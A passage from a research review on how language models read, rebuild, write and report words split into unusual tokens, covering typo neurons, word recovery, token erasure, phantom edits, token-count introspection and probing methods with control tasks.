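A few neurons scored far higher than the rest in all the models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the top 0.5 percent in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, its accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 86 to 73 percent, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Its accuracy on unaltered definitions fell too, from 100 to 84 percent, so these neurons also help the model process correctly spelled text. The effects were smaller in larger Gemma models.

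Networks can therefore respond differently to a misspelled word and an odd split of the correct one, even if they do badly when asked to choose between them. It is less clear what the neurons respond to, because an inserted letter or digit creates character combinations that never occur in the correct word, and a neuron could react to those without representing the word as misspelled. The scores are also averages over many examples, and Tsuji and colleagues did not test whether these neurons could identify the misspelling in a single pair such as "farmer" and "farme".

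## Rebuilding words inside the network

The models that Zheng and colleagues tested could identify words like "revelation" when they were split into single letters. *Detokenization* combines a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word. Some researchers call it *word recovery* when the word is split into unfamiliar tokens. Detokenization may explain why models can read oddly split text, but it can happen without the model detecting that the split is odd.

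### Whole words at the last token

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) proposed that models have an *inner lexicon*, a store of whole words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They looked for these words in the hidden state at a word's last token, which can draw on all of the word's tokens.

They first tested whether Llama 2's hidden states differ between words and non-words. They took 10,000 words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made non-words by shuffling the tokens between words. Each token kept its usual place, so "ing" still came at the end. A classifier that compares a hidden state with its four nearest neighbours told the two groups apart with up to 89 percent accuracy. When they used the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61 percent. The difference therefore depends on the word being complete, not just on its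 tokens often occurring together.

To find which word a hidden state represented, Kaplan and colleagues took words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them at random, for example "cats" into ca | ts. They compared the hidden state at the last token with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This is a version of the logit lens that looks for the current word instead of the next one. At layer 15 of 32, the closest match was the original word more than 80 percent of the time. When they added a typo instead of splitting the word, the closest match was the correctly spelled word about 40 percent of the time.

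Words that are always split into several tokens have no embedding of their own, so this comparison doesn't work for them. Instead, the researchers prompted the model to repeat a word twice and put the hidden state where the word should be. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 produced the correct tokens 64 percent of the time. For 22.6 percent of the words, it didn't produce the correct tokens with the state from any layer, which may mean that those words aren't in the inner lexicon.

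The rebuilding seems to have two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last token attends strongly to the word's earlier tokens, then mostly stops attending to them. Feed-forward blocks then add the representation of the whole word. To test the second step, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into eat | ing and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5 percent of the layers. The share of words they could identify from the hidden state fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing random outputs made little difference. This result is partly built into the method, because they removed the outputs that pointed towards the word they were looking for.

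A test with capital cities avoids that problem. Llama 2 named the right capital 88 percent of the time when country names that are normally single tokens were split in two. Removing some randomly chosen feed-forward outputs lowered its accuracy to 74 percent, while removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41 percent.

Kaplan and colleagues also used the rebuilt representations as new vocabulary entries. After they briefly trained only these entries, Llama 2 could read and write multi-token words as single tokens. This shortened its input by 10.5 to 14.5 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) extends the method using the finding that models rebuild progressively larger pieces of a word before recovering the whole word.

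### Token erasure

If the hidden state at the last token comes to represent the whole word, it may no longer clearly represent the token itself. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this in two Llama models. One of its examples is "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into n | ort | he | astern. None of these tokens means "north" or "east", so the model can't get the word's meaning by combining the meanings of its tokens.

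They trained linear probes to predict the token at the current position, the next one, or one of the three before it, with a separate probe for each layer and distance. In ordinary text, accuracy for current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers. At the last token of a word or name with several tokens, it dropped sharply in the early layers. In "northeastern", for example, probes on the hidden state of the last token, "astern", would soon fail to identify that token or the "he" before it. Earlier tokens in a name did not show such a sharp drop.

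Feucht and colleagues used this effect to score how strongly a model treats a sequence of tokens as a unit:

ψ = [δ(last token) + Σ ± δ(earlier tokens)] / (1 + 2n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sequence, and δ is the fall between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. The sum covers the one or two tokens before each position. A fall raises the sequence's score if the token is inside the sequence and lowers it if the token is outside. In "Calgary", which is split into Cal | g | ary, a fall in the probability of "Cal" therefore lowers the score of the incomplete sequence g | ary.

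The score identified individual words poorly. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 44.9 percent of these were words or names with several tokens. But it found only 1.6 percent of all such words in the articles. For Llama 3, which has a vocabulary four times as large, only 5 percent of the sequences were words or names.

"Erasure" is also too strong, because a linear probe can fail to read information that is still there. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer, two different token sequences almost never produce exactly the same final hidden state at the last token. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no matching states. In principle, the last hidden state therefore distinguishes ca | ts from "cats", though this doesn't mean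 the model uses the difference.

Models can also use a word's individual tokens, which remain available at their own positions, and they do so when a task requires an exact copy. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two largely separate groups of attention heads that copy text. One group copies a word token by token, and the other attends to the end of the word and copies it as a unit. Switching off the heads that copy whole words made Llama 2 worse at translation and synonyms, but not at copying random tokens. When the researchers instead switched off 32 token-copying heads, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy exactly. Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

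### Recovering words from single characters

Kaplan and colleagues split words into at most five pieces. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Zhipeng Yang and colleagues made every character a separate token. They gave three instruction-tuned models four sets of multiple-choice questions in this form and measured how many of the usual tokens they could find in the models' hidden states.

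At each character, they compared the hidden state with the input embeddings and kept the five best matches. The recovery score for layer ℓ is

R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

where T is the set of different tokens in the text's canonical tokenization and P(ℓ) is the set of all matches found at that layer. Suppose that the canonical tokens of "What is natural gas?" are the four words and the question mark. If all of them except "natural" appear among the matches, the score is 4/5, or 80 percent.

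The highest score at any layer ranged from 51.1 to 96.8 percent, depending on the model and the questions. The measure is somewhat generous because it counts a token that appears anywhere in the text, even far from its own letters. When Yang and colleagues counted only matches at a token's own letters, the scores fell slightly but the pattern across layers stayed the same. Longer tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, which recovered 86 percent of two-letter tokens but only 39 percent of tokens with five or more letters.

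To find out how the models combine letters, the researchers blocked attention among the characters of each canonical token. Blocking it in only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores for every model and set of questions. In one example, they blocked attention only among the letters of "France" in a question about its capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from over 99.9 percent to 18 percent, and "Rome", "Berlin" and "Madrid" were among the next most likely answers. The model could still process the rest of the question, but had lost most of the information about which country it named.

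This is good evidence that the letters of a word have to exchange information in the early layers. It is weaker evidence that the exchange has to produce the canonical token, because blocking it would disrupt any method of combining letters into a meaning.

### Whether models depend on the recovered words

Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the recovered word from the hidden states. They treated the output embedding w of a canonical token as the direction that represents it, and changed the hidden state h at each of the token's characters to

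h − ⟨h, w⟩w

where ⟨h, w⟩ measures how far h points in the direction of w. If w has length 1, this removes exactly the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged. They applied the change from a chosen layer through to the last. Starting in the early layers lowered accuracy substantially, while starting later had little effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, but removing word directions from that point on still did a lot of damage.

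The researchers conclude that word recovery is necessary for understanding text split into characters. But removing the direction for "France" may also remove what the model knows about France. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which describes a way to erase concepts from a model by editing its token embeddings, supports the view that embeddings often encode knowledge about a concept. A useful comparison would be to remove the same directions while the model reads text in its usual tokens, where single-token words need no rebuilding. If accuracy fell just as much, the experiment would show that models need the meanings of words, but not that they need to recover the usual tokens.

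Yang and colleagues don't report that comparison, or one with random directions. Starting earlier also changes the hidden states at more layers, which could account for some of the extra damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, the input and output embeddings are separate, so the direction they removed was not the one they had used to find the word.

Differences between models also raise doubts about the causal claim. The table gives the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

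| Model | Highest recovery score | Accuracy, usual tokens | Accuracy, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 52.8% |

Across these models, the share of recovered tokens doesn't predict how well a model copes with single characters. Gemma and Qwen did equally well on single characters, though Gemma's recovery score was almost twice Qwen's. Llama also had a higher recovery score than Qwen, but it lost 35.8 points while Qwen lost 2.3.

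Part of the explanation may be that the score misses some recovered words. Qwen could represent a word in a form that doesn't resemble its input embedding, and the method would count the word as lost. Yang and colleagues emphasise timing instead, since Llama recovers most of its tokens only in the later layers. Within a model family, models with stronger early recovery had smaller losses. Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. But larger models are better at many things, so size might improve recovery and robustness independently.

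Timing doesn't explain the results for Mistral-7B either. It recovered words through its layers in broadly the same way as Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy fell from 83.5 to 25.1 percent, about the same as guessing among four answers. A model can apparently recover many of the words in a question and still fail to answer it.

### Why some splits fail

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) examined why a model can rebuild a word from one split but not from another. They split single-token words in two and measured *canonicity*, the similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state for the whole word, both taken from the second-to-last layer. A canonicity of 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

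Llama 2's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78 percent of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, but in only 24 percent among the lowest fifth. The split ad | vanced worked well, and the model predicted continuations like "technology". After advance | d, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet". A split that follows the parts of a word can therefore be harder to repair than one that doesn't.

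To separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward blocks, they paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a piece. For example, po | or had a canonicity of 0.91 and err | or only 0.48. Both end in the same piece, so the difference must come from information that attention brings from the first piece. Copying the attention output of the model's second layer from the successful run into the failed one closed 53 percent of the gap between them, on average. When the two words shared their first piece instead, as "folder" and "food" do if both are split after "fo", copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53 percent.

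Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward block combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, although older models that encode word order differently needed more layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found signs of this process in GPT-2's weights, without running the model on any text. For the token "iens", one attention head in the first layer gives its highest scores to "sap" and "Al", which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens".

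These results broadly agree with Kaplan and colleagues' two steps, but Busigin and Pinter dispute that the feed-forward blocks look words up in a store. When they gradually scaled the second layer's feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden jump. However, the result doesn't clearly favour either account, because they scaled the output after the block had computed it, and scaling a retrieved vector might also have a gradual effect.

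### Typo neurons and typo heads

The model also has to identify a familiar word from unfamiliar tokens when a word is misspelled. Tsuji and colleagues call the neurons that respond specifically to misspellings *typo neurons*. Gemma 2 had many in its early layers, while the Llama 3 models and Qwen 2.5 had many in their last layers. All these models also had some in the middle layers, where the researchers think models use the wider context to work out the intended word.

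Switching off the top 0.5 percent of these neurons made other models worse at naming words from both correctly spelled and misspelled definitions, as it did in the smallest Gemma 2 model. The table shows how accuracy changed in four of the other models.

| Model | Correct spelling | One misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% → 93% | 93% → 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 83% | 94% → 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% → 86% | 92% → 80% |
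| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% → 92% | 95% → 82% |

Tsuji and colleagues tested ten models, and in seven of them accuracy fell by at least as many points on correctly spelled definitions as on misspelled ones. The other three were all Qwen models. They conclude that typo neurons also help models process grammar and word structure in general. But naming words from definitions doesn't isolate grammar, so it is less certain what this wider role is.

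They looked for *typo heads* by measuring how far each attention head's attention was from an even spread over the text. They then compared the results for misspelled text with those for the normal and re-split versions, as they had for neurons. The most distinctive heads spread their attention more widely when a word was misspelled, which could mean that these heads gather clues from the context.

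Switching off the top 1.5 percent of heads gave inconsistent results. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off typo heads lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95 to 67 percent, but switching off random heads lowered it to 33 percent. In Qwen 2.5 3B, switching off typo heads lowered accuracy from 92 to 41 percent, while switching off random heads made little difference. The method also can't distinguish heads that repair a misspelling from heads that the misspelling disrupts. One typo head in Gemma 2 9B normally responds to sentence boundaries and seemed to have been disrupted by the error.

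### Repairing a split without detecting it

Word recovery could correct for an unusual split without recording that it happened. Similarly, a program that converts text to lower case handles "HOTHOUSE" correctly, but its output doesn't show that the word was in capitals. A model already has to combine tokens to read words that are split in ordinary text, such as n | ort | he | astern. It can apply the same process to ca | ts without recording that the tokenizer would have kept "cats" whole. The better this works, the more the hidden state at "ts" resembles the state for "cats", and the harder it is for later layers to detect the odd split.

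Busigin and Pinter's results fit this description. When two words shared their first piece, the attention output that reached the last piece was nearly the same whether or not the model went on to rebuild the word. They conclude that this output carries information about the first piece and isn't a general signal of successful rebuilding.

They could nevertheless predict success from the hidden states. In Llama 2's early layers, a linear probe ranked a successful split above a failed one 94 percent of the time for isolated words and 97 percent of the time for words in sentences. But every split in this test was non-canonical, so the result doesn't show that the probe can tell non-canonical splits from canonical ones. The probe could also have learned which final pieces tend to occur in failed splits. The researchers never put splits of the same word in both the training and test sets, but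 different words can end in the same piece, such as the "n" of show | n and media | n.

*Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that models pay more attention to a word's form as its letters become more scrambled. This extra effort isn't proof of detection either, because a badly scrambled word may just take more work to reconstruct, as a word with more tokens takes more layers to rebuild. A model detects odd splits only if it has an internal state that distinguishes ca | ts from words that normally have several tokens, like n | ort | he | astern, and none of these studies tested for one.

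## Writing a word in unusual tokens, and reporting on one's own tokens

A model that can rebuild oddly split words may still split words oddly when it writes, and may be unable to describe any split when asked. Zheng and colleagues' misspelling test covered only words the models read. The tokens models produce when writing, and their answers to questions about tokens, are further evidence of whether they detect how a word is split.

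### How often models write non-canonical tokens

Models normally see only canonical sequences in training, so an ideal model would never write any other kind. Real models do, as Vieira and colleagues explain, because the last step of a transformer gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. With the toy tokenizer, a model that has just written "hot" could continue with "house", spelling "hothouse" correctly but in two tokens that never occur side by side in its training text.

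*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models produce non-canonical splits. The table shows the share of German outputs with at least one such split.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into German | 6% | 18% |
| Correcting typing errors | 10% | 19% |
| Rephrasing | 6% | 5% |
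| Solving maths problems | 22% | 29% |

Commercial models did this too. When Chatzi and colleagues ran the same prompt 100 times, models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes produced identical German text with different numbers of tokens. Customers pay by the token, so the same text can have different prices. These differences in token count were more common in languages such as Turkish and Swahili than in English.

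These rates count whole outputs, and a single odd token is enough to make an output non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues proved that with BPE, no later token can make the sequence canonical again. If each token had a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the sequence, the chance for an output of 200 tokens would be

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18 percent

In an informal, unpublished estimate from 2026 that counted tokens instead, 0 to 5 percent were non-canonical, depending on the context. The share was close to zero for English prompts.

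It is unclear whether larger models write fewer odd splits. The same informal work found a strong decline with size within model families, but other researchers who measured whole outputs did not find one. Both could be right, since a model that makes fewer errors per token can still have errors in as many outputs if those outputs are longer. Vieira and colleagues estimated how much better a model would predict real text if it could write only canonical sequences, and their results also show no clear trend with size. The gain in bits per text is −log₂ Z, where Z is the probability that a text the model writes without a prompt is canonical throughout. For Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the gains were about 1.5, 0.8 and 1.4 bits, so Z was roughly 35, 55 and 38 percent.

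Those percentages are low partly because a model without a prompt may write anything. Geh and colleagues found that most non-canonical sequences in unprompted text were code or languages other than English. Rare words can also lead to non-canonical sequences. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", one model gave the sequence Hyp | no | patu | rist a probability of 0.9948 and the canonical Hyp | nop | atu | rist a probability of 0.0004.

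Once a model has written a word in odd tokens, it tends to repeat them. Chatzi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate longer articles into German and looked at words that it first wrote in non-canonical tokens. In 88 percent of cases, it used the same tokens every time the word came up again. In 10 percent it switched to the canonical tokens for all later uses, and in 2 percent it used both. The split therefore influences what the model writes next, but this doesn't show that the model registers the split as odd, because copying earlier tokens one by one would produce the same pattern. The token-copying attention heads that Feucht, Todd and colleagues found in Llama models could do this copying.

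Preventing odd splits made little difference to output quality. Chatzi and colleagues blocked every token that would have made the sequence non-canonical, and compared the results with the models' unrestricted output. Qwen's accuracy on the maths problems was 62 percent with the block and 63 percent without it.

### Writing "keyboard" as two tokens

A prompt can also lead a model to split a word unusually. In a small, unpublished test from 2026, the prompt told Llama-3.2-1B to write "key" immediately followed by "board". "Keyboard" is normally a single token, but the model wrote it as key | board in all 8 cases where it produced the word. It also used non-canonical tokens every time for "lighthouse" and "overflow" (6 of 6 each), "upload" and "everyone" (4 of 4 each), "background" and "outside" (3 of 3 each) and "something" (1 of 1), but not always for "download" (2 of 3) or "inside" (1 of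 3). Overall, 38 of the 41 correctly written words had non-canonical tokens.

The model was probably copying "key" and "board", which appeared as separate words in the prompt, rather than choosing an unusual split. Copying them in order gives key | board. To write the canonical token, the model would have had to combine the two words into a third and use a token that wasn't in the prompt. The test covered only a few answers per word, and several other prompts didn't produce the effect.

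### Replacing a word with itself

In the keyboard test, the model wrote a new word by copying old tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) describe the opposite case, in which a model told to replace a word writes the same word again in different tokens. They took news articles of 100 to 600 words, bracketed 5 percent of the words (excluding very common ones such as "the"), and told models to replace the bracketed words and leave everything else alone. They tested open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 270 million to 30 billion parameters.

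They sorted more than 11,000 attempts into three groups. In the first, the model replaced the word, for example "get" with "receive". In the second, it repeated the word in the same tokens. In the third, it wrote the same word in different tokens, which they call a *phantom edit*. With the toy tokenizer, replacing ho | th | ou | se with hot | house would be a phantom edit.

Phantom edits occurred in all four families and persisted in the larger models. Ayoobi and colleagues identified eight types. In the table, ␣ stands for a space.

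| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Losing the space at the start of a token | ␣February → February |
| Making the space a separate token | ␣Guy → ␣ \| Guy |
| Replacing the space with a line break | ␣However → line break \| However |
| Splitting a whole word | unbelievable → un \| bel \| ievable |
| Splitting a name differently | Jub \| ilee → J \| ub \| ilee |
| Separating a prefix | repaid → re \| paid |
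| Splitting an acronym | HIV → H \| IV |
| Separating a final "s" | rights → right \| s |

Ayoobi and colleagues argue that a model treats the new tokens as a new word, and so "believes" that it has followed the instruction. If so, models fail to recognize that two token sequences spell the same word, even though they can often read re-split text correctly.

The most common type of phantom edit can be explained more simply by the model dropping the brackets around a word. In a closer look at Gemma 3 4B, 72.2 percent of phantom edits replaced one token with one other token. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute this mainly to words that have two vocabulary entries, one with a leading space and one without. The brackets can determine which entry is canonical. In "[February]", the word follows a bracket and would normally get the token without a space, while in ordinary text it follows a space and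 gets the other one. A model that failed to replace the word but dropped the brackets would therefore write a different token if it used the canonical one for the new position.

The brackets don't explain cases such as un | bel | ievable. In the same analysis, 19.7 percent of phantom edits used more tokens than the original word and 2.3 percent used fewer. The model may still have been copying the word in these cases, since models sometimes write words in odd tokens without being asked to change anything. If odd splits were much more common in the bracketed words than in the unbracketed ones, which the models were supposed to copy, the instruction to replace the bracketed words would be the likely cause.

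Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits and ran the task again. Phantom edits fell to about 5 percent or less in every model, and most models also repeated fewer words in their original tokens. The researchers conclude that the models had already been able to find replacements, and that the alternative tokens had interfered. The models evidently could produce other words when those tokens were blocked. But blocking some of the tokens that spell a word makes the word harder to write, whatever the model's reason for writing it, so the same improvement would be likely if the models had been copying.

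### Asking a model about its tokens

A more direct approach is to ask a model how many tokens a word has, or where the tokenizer splits it. The post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* argues that training does little to encourage models to answer such questions from their own internal states. When training includes a question about a model's inner workings, it rewards the answer in the training text, whether or not that answer is true of the model being trained. For example, a web page that gives GPT-4o's split of "strawberry" may be wrong for a model with a different tokenizer.

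The post's author asked several models to count the tokens in a sentence and to write sentences with a set number of tokens. None could do either reliably, though their answers were plausible and occasionally right by chance. The tests were informal, with no reported error rates.

The author nevertheless thinks that models probably "know" the number, because it is such a prominent property of their input. Someone replying to the post doubts this, since little in training rewards an exact count. Even training a model to stay within a token limit would mostly reward estimates to the nearest few hundred. The probe that could apparently find the number of tokens in a word from BERT's input embeddings doesn't show whether models know the number, because the probe may have done the counting itself.

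Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its answers, could encourage some self-knowledge. The post gives the example of a reasoning model that recognizes that a question is too hard for it and says so instead of inventing an answer. But knowing where the tokenizer splits a word would rarely improve an answer, so this training might not teach a model about its own tokens.

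Models have also done badly at the related task of counting the words in their own output. In *Can I understand what I create?* (2024), GPT-4 was right only 3 percent of the time. The researchers had expected the task to be fairly simple for a system that writes one token at a time, but words and tokens are different units. GPT-4 is also now an old model. Failing to report a count doesn't mean that a model can't use one, as Llama-3.1-70B did when it wrote sentences of a requested length.

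### Separating self-knowledge from general knowledge

Correct answers about tokens wouldn't prove that a model has access to its own tokens. It could estimate a word's token count by dividing its length by four, the usual average number of characters per token in English, or recall a published example. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) studied the same problem outside tokenization in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters to see whether a model's statements about language reflect its own internal knowledge or only knowledge that similar models share.

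In one experiment, they used pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail that makes one of them ungrammatical. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

Δ_direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the second measure, Δ_asked, they asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". When both sentences appeared in one question, they averaged the results over both orders so that a bias toward the first option wouldn't affect the measure.

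A model's answers could agree with its probabilities simply because both reflect English grammar. Song and colleagues therefore also compared each model's answers with the probabilities of other models, including near-copies such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting values. If a model's answers can draw on its own knowledge, they should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-copy.

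The models did well whether scored by their answers or by their probabilities, so they evidently understood the questions. But the two measures agreed only weakly, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Models' answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once Song and colleagues accounted for similarity, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than another model's.

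In a second experiment, models were asked which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random words, which have no correct continuation that all the models could have learned, so individual preferences could show more clearly. Models still had no advantage in predicting themselves.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or commercial models might do better. They also contrast their results with those of Binder and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict their own behaviour were better at it than other models trained on the same facts. Binder and colleagues' study did not control for how similar the models were in other respects, and its models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection.

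### Comparisons for a test of token reports

An equivalent test for tokens would check whether a model's answers match its own tokenizer's splits better than those of a second model's tokenizer. The two models should be as similar as possible apart from their tokenizers, and the 14 TokSuite models come close to this. If the model with GPT-2's tokenizer described GPT-2's splits better than Llama 3.2's, and the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer did the reverse, general knowledge about tokenizers couldn't explain the difference. But these models are small and would probably need some training in answering questions first.

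Even that result could come from memory, because a model might have learned which pieces usually make up a word without being able to tell which pieces it has just received. Researchers could use non-canonical input to tell these possibilities apart. With the toy tokenizer, they could give a model "hothouse" once as ho | th | ou | se and once as hot | house, and ask each time how many tokens the word has. If the model reports the tokens it received, it should answer four and then two. If it estimates from the word's length or recalls the usual split, it should give the same answer both times, because the text is identical.

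For tokens that a model writes, the comparison could follow Song and colleagues more closely. Gemma's preference for tongue | less over the canonical split of "tongueless" is a difference between two probabilities, as is a preference between two sentences. Researchers could ask Gemma which split it would use for many such words, then check whether its answers match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-copy with the same tokenizer.

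If a model failed these tests, researchers could train it on examples of correct reports and then test it on new words and splits. Success would show that the model can learn to report its tokens, but not that it could do so before the training. Researchers could also train a probe on the model's hidden states for the same inputs, to check whether they contain information about the split.

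## Is there an internal signal for a bad split, or only a successful probe?

Researchers could probably train a probe to pick out oddly split words from a model's hidden states. Its success wouldn't settle whether the model itself registers that a split is odd, because the probe could be doing the work. Someone who says that a model "detects" an odd split might mean any of four things:

1. A classifier can decode the odd split from the model's hidden states.
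2. The hidden states contain a feature for odd splits as such, separate from features for rare words, misspellings or particular tokens.
3. The model uses that feature, so changing the feature changes the output.
4. The model can report the odd split when asked.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can detect information far more accurately than the model can report it. The researchers gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its hidden states at one of them without changing the text, and asked it which sentence had been altered. Early in the model's training, a linear probe identified the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model did so 11.1 percent of the time, the same as guessing. For the released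 base model, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. The information was present almost from the start of training, but the model only later became able to use it to answer. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model received none.

### Why odd splits are easy to decode

Detecting an odd split with a probe is almost trivial because the tokens are the model's input. The embeddings of ho | th | ou | se and hot | house differ from the first position onwards, before any layer has processed them. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that this difference also survives, in principle, to the last hidden state. The important question is which clue a probe uses to detect the split.

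The easiest clue for a probe is a token that hardly ever occurs in canonical text. BPE builds long tokens from shorter ones, and the shorter ones stay in the vocabulary even if the longer ones replace nearly all their occurrences. Suppose the toy tokenizer's training text contains "house" thousands of times but almost no other words with "hou". The token "hou" then almost never appears unless someone has re-split a word. A probe that memorised this token would classify hou | se correctly, even if the model represented nothing about the split beyond the token's identity.

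The number of tokens is another clue. Re-splitting usually increases it, and a probe can infer it from position information, as the syllable probe of BERT probably did. Re-split text also has shorter tokens on average. If researchers compare re-split common words with rare words that normally have several tokens, a probe can use the words' frequency or meaning instead of their splits.

The sequence hot | house is harder to classify because both tokens are common in canonical text and only the combination is odd. Sato and Sasano's results suggest that a model can learn to give such combinations almost no probability. But an unexpected word in its usual tokens also has a low probability, so a probe could be detecting unexpected text in general rather than odd splits.

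### What researchers have measured directly

No published study seems to have isolated a feature for odd splits. The closest is Busigin and Pinter's early-layer probe of whether a model will rebuild a split word. They built it from the fifths of splits with the highest and lowest canonicity (similarity to the whole word's hidden state). The probe is the direction from the average failed split to the average successful one:

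d = (μ_successful − μ_failed) / ‖μ_successful − μ_failed‖

A split's score is the component of its hidden state along this direction. In Llama 2, a direction found with isolated words still ranked successful splits above failed ones 91 percent of the time when the team tested it on other words in Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, the figures ranged from 76 to 94 percent for isolated words and from 86 to 99 percent for words in sentences when the team fitted a separate probe to each.

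This direction can't be a general signal for odd splits. "Shown" is normally a single token, so sh | own and show | n are equally non-canonical, but the probe is meant to put them on opposite sides because the model rebuilds the word well from sh | own and badly from show | n. Busigin and Pinter also left out words that normally have several tokens, because their measure of success compares each split with the word's single-token version.

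They do provide causal evidence about the rebuilding itself. When they copied the second layer's attention output from a successful split into a failed one that shared its last piece, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the successful split's word in 27.6 percent of cases, up from 3.5 percent. Copying the output from an unrelated word instead gave 3.9 percent. But they copied whole attention outputs and didn't edit the direction their probe reads, so we don't know whether the model uses that direction.

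Wolf and colleagues show that the effects of a split reach later tokens. They re-split users' instructions but kept the usual tokens for the markers around them, then compared the hidden states at the last marker:

distance = ‖h(re-split) − h(canonical)‖² / ‖h(canonical)‖²

Identical states would have a distance of 0, and perpendicular states of equal length would have a distance of 2. For ordinary instructions, the distance in the last layer of an instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B averaged 0.35. The token at that position was the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from the earlier tokens. That difference could reflect a signal that the text was oddly split, a partly misread instruction, or a longer input. After the team trained the model to behave the same way however they split the instruction, the distance fell to about 0.05.

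Their probes tested for the topic of a request and whether the model would refuse it, not for odd splits. The training also made the model's refusals more robust to random misspellings, which suggests that the model handles odd splits and misspellings in partly the same way.

The other candidate signals are no more specific to bad splits. Zheng and colleagues' misspelling test does not show whether models treat an odd split as a spelling mistake or just find the question hard. Tsuji and colleagues found neurons that respond to misspellings, but their score subtracts the response to re-split words, so it would exclude any neuron most active for odd splits. The word recovery described in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* could happen without any signal that the word needed recovering.

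In an informal online discussion in August 2026, researchers who study re-splitting said they did not yet know whether non-canonical text is easy to identify from hidden states, with a linear probe or any other kind. A text can be split in so many ways that the non-canonical ones might not all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a nearest-neighbour classifier might work better. One of the researchers suspected that models write odd tokens because error correction fails, not because they have a feature for non-canonical text, but was unsure.

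These studies all concern non-canonical splits, but a canonical split can also be awkward, like ho | th | ou | se. To register that split as odd, a model would have to relate the word to "hot" and "house", or to the hyphenated "hot-house", which has different tokens. None of the studies tested for such a signal.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The standard safeguard against a probe that has learned the task itself is a *control task*, in which the labels are random. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) credits the idea to Hewitt and Liang (2019). To apply it to odd splits, researchers could label each token "odd" or "ordinary" by coin toss, keep that label wherever the token appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with splitting, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which token received which label.

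*Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Suppose a probe identifies odd splits with 94 percent accuracy and predicts the random labels with 89 percent accuracy, so its selectivity is only 5 points. A probe that can learn random labels this well could have reached most of its 94 percent by memorising tokens. A simpler probe with 85 percent accuracy on the real labels and 55 percent on the random ones would be better evidence, because its selectivity is 30 points.

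A small difference also needs a large test. If each score in the first example came from 200 words, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 200 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 200) = 0.028

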